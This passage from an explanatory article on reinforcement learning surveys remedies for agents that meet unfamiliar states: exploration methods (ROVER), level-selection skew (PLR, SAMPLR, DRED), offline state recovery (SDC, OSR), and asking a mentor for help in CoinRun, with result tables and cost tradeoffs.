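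ROVER estimates the visits with a learned model of the environment. Where the model has no data, it predicts almost nothing, which adds almost nothing to the sum, so entering unknown territory seems to carry no penalty. ROVER therefore assigns these predictions to an artificial state with a fixed penalty. In a deliberately harsh test, the model learned only from the latest batch of data. The policy went back and forth among the first few rooms without the artificial state, but with it, the policy expanded into new rooms and kept visiting the old ones.

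After training, ROVER's policy could cover a whole maze again with about a tenth of the samples it had needed the first time. Such a policy might serve as the exploring policy in Explore-Go, though neither research team tested this. ROVER's experiments used small mazes with four actions, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a robot.

### When the choice of levels creates a new skew

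Broader data can also mislead an agent if they misrepresent how often things happen. Many developers generate large numbers of *levels*, which are variations of one environment, and use an algorithm to select the ones the agent can learn most from. One such algorithm, prioritized level replay (PLR), can favor levels where it estimates that the agent's score is furthest below the best possible score.

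Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. Icy levels are difficult, so the algorithm should select many of them. If the car can't see the ice in advance, it learns that any road may well be icy, and it drives slowly even in fair weather. (If it could see the ice, the extra practice would do no harm, because it could slow down only where needed.)

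Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which selects the levels an agent trains on, can teach the agent the wrong choice by changing how often each choice is correct. Researchers tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then has to eat an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and worth 3 points, while the banana is correct in the other 30% and worth 10. Always choosing the apple therefore scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, and always choosing the banana scores 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the apple were correct in 90% of the selected levels, it would average 2.7 points in training and the banana only 1, so the agent would learn to choose the apple. PLR kept changing the balance between the fruits, and its agents did worst. The problem disappeared when the researchers held the apple's share at 70% and let PLR select only the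 rooms.

Holding the ice at its natural rate would also prevent the skew in the driving task, but the car would get little practice on ice. A method called SAMPLR instead lets the algorithm select icy levels and corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, it uses the agent's experience so far and the natural rates to work out how likely ice is on the rest of the track. It then places ice there at random with that probability in a second simulator, and the agent learns from the result of its action in that simulator. A car that has already hit several icy patches will therefore meet more ice in the second simulator than one that has hit none.

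The table gives average scores on Formula 1 tracks over 10 training runs. The natural rate of ice varies by track and averages about 6%.

| Ice on the test track | Levels drawn at random | PLR | PLR with natural ice rates | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

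SAMPLR did well at the natural rate and better than the other methods on heavy ice. PLR did worst in every row because it selected too little ice, the opposite of the problem in the example. This is probably because dry tracks allow higher scores and PLR's estimate of the shortfall grows with the score. So even a designer who expects adaptive selection to skew the data may guess the wrong direction.

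SAMPLR requires the natural rates, but *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) requires only a sample of levels from the distribution of interest. *DRED* also defines a measure of the skew, the *shift-induced gap*. This is the agent's average score with levels weighted by how often the algorithm selects them, minus its average score with the original training levels weighted equally. If an agent scores 10 on level A and 4 on level B, and the algorithm selects A nine times out of ten, the averages are 9.4 and 7, so the gap is 2.4.

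The problem appeared in the video game Miner. With PLR, adding more training levels narrowed the difference between training and test scores, normally a good sign, but only because scores on the training levels fell. The agent still scored well when the training levels appeared in the proportions that PLR selected.

DRED trains a generative model on the descriptions of the original levels and blends pairs of these levels into new ones. It keeps a new level only if the agent has solved it at least once, and it relies mostly on the original levels early in training. Garcin and colleagues tested it in mazes where the agent sees only adjacent squares. Moss is more common near the goal and lava is more common far from it, so following the moss helps the agent find the goal. Algorithms that ignore this pattern when generating levels produce many in which following the moss does not help.

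DRED's agents, starting from 512 levels, scored 1.2 times as high as the next best method's agents on new levels from the same distribution. They solved twice as many levels on unusual layouts that kept the pattern, and three times as many on mazes with nine times the area. These results are averages over five training runs. The researchers designed the task to expose this kind of skew, so the advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

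### Steering back to familiar states

An offline agent can't collect the missing data, but it can learn not to drift further from the data it has. Zhang, Shao and colleagues, in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to do this while it also learns to earn reward. Their method, SDC, adds these steps to the training:

1. Take a recorded state and shift it slightly at random, to imitate a small drift.
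2. Let the policy choose an action in the shifted state, and use a learned model to predict the next state.
3. Compare this prediction with the states that normally follow the original state in the data.
4. Adjust the policy to bring them closer together.

The first test of SDC (state deviation correction) used a simple map with an obstacle on the way to the goal. Every run in the training data started at a height of 0.8 or less, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test runs started between 0.8 and 0.9. Two standard offline methods, CQL and BEAR, kept to the recorded behavior and failed from these slightly higher starts. SDC did much better because it steered the agent back to the recorded route.

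Very small random shifts gave the policy no practice in unfamiliar states. When the shifts were large, the recorded states were too far away to show which action was right, and performance fell.

In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan call the underlying idea the *state recovery principle*. Their method, OSR, uses an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that takes a current state and a desired next state and outputs an action that leads from the first to the second. The policy learns to imitate these actions from shifted states. This avoids predicting a robot's entire next state.

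Another, more direct test of recovery used random actions to knock simulated robots off course mid-run. All the methods trained on the same recordings, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy. The table gives average scores over four seeds, first without a disturbance and then with 20 steps of random actions. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
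| HalfCheetah | 62 → 42 | 101 → 83 | 95 → 92 |
| Walker2d | 99 → 52 | 105 → 96 | 114 → 110 |
| Hopper | 111 → 54 | 113 → 89 | 113 → 106 |

On Hopper, the three methods had almost the same normal score, which gave no hint of how differently they would handle the disturbance.

Both methods depend on a familiar state being close by. The theory behind OSR assumes that the agent has drifted only a little and can reach a familiar state in a single action. In the twelve-cell world, the agent can return to the corridor in one move from A but needs three from C. A policy trained only on small shifts from the corridor may not pick the right first move from C. A robot lying on its back also can't get to its feet in a single action. The disturbances in the table were mild enough for OSR to keep most of its score, so they don't show what it would do in such a state.

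A familiar state may also be the wrong place to go. Returning to the usual route, for example, won't help if an obstacle has blocked it.

### Asking for help

An agent that can't recover by itself could call a supervisor. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right during training but can be anywhere in the test, where an agent trained with PPO often jumps over it and carries on to the right. No training level has a coin in the middle, so the agent could not have reached these states during training, however much it explored.

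When the agent asked for help, a second agent that had trained on the test levels chose the first agent's next action. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask, testing each on 1,000 levels. Five of the rules measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. All five raised its score, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely asked when it came to the coin.

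The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. It did better, especially when its input was the PPO network's internal activity rather than the image on the screen.

An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as the best version of the detector, for the same number of requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread throughout the level, so some come before the mistake. An agent with a 5% chance of asking at each step has a 92% chance of asking at least once in any 50 steps.

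Two more policies were trained on the test levels to decide when to ask, as a test of how much better the timing could be. Both did far better than all the other rules. One used the image on the screen and asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The other used the PPO network's internal activity and asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

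This suggests that the PPO network did not represent the coin. Running to the right had always worked in training, so the network could succeed without recognizing the coin, just as the agent in the T-Maze could succeed without remembering the signal. An alarm that relies on the network's internal activity can't respond to something the network doesn't represent.

### What the remedies cost

Exploration is harmless in a gridworld but can be dangerous on real equipment. A robot that seeks out rarely visited states may drive off a table or down a staircase. A safety filter could prevent this, but it would also keep those states out of the data. Exploration also takes time. If K is 50, Explore-Go explores for an average of 25 steps per episode, and if the agent then needs another 25 to reach the goal, it learns the task from only half of its experience.

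A simulator removes the danger, and some remedies can't work without one. SAMPLR and Self-Trajectory Augmentation both must restore an exact state, which is rarely possible with a real car or robot. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a learned model could replace the simulator in SAMPLR, but they did not test this. The model would have its own gaps wherever it had little training data.

Steering an agent back to familiar states requires neither new data nor a simulator, but it can reduce the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues report that SDC scored higher than CQL on 12 of 15 standard data sets. On expert recordings of Walker2d, however, SDC scored 108 and CQL scored 154. SDC may have scored lower there because staying close to the recorded states ruled out a better way of walking.

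Answering requests for help takes the supervisor's time. Trinh and colleagues recorded how often the agent asked but did not deduct points for it, because the value of that time varies so much between applications. Suppose each request deducts 0.1 points and a level lasts 100 steps. Asking in 10% of steps then deducts 1 point per level. A coin is worth 10 points, so the help has to raise the success rate by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a mistake can do lasting damage, many more requests are justified, but only if they come before the mistake.
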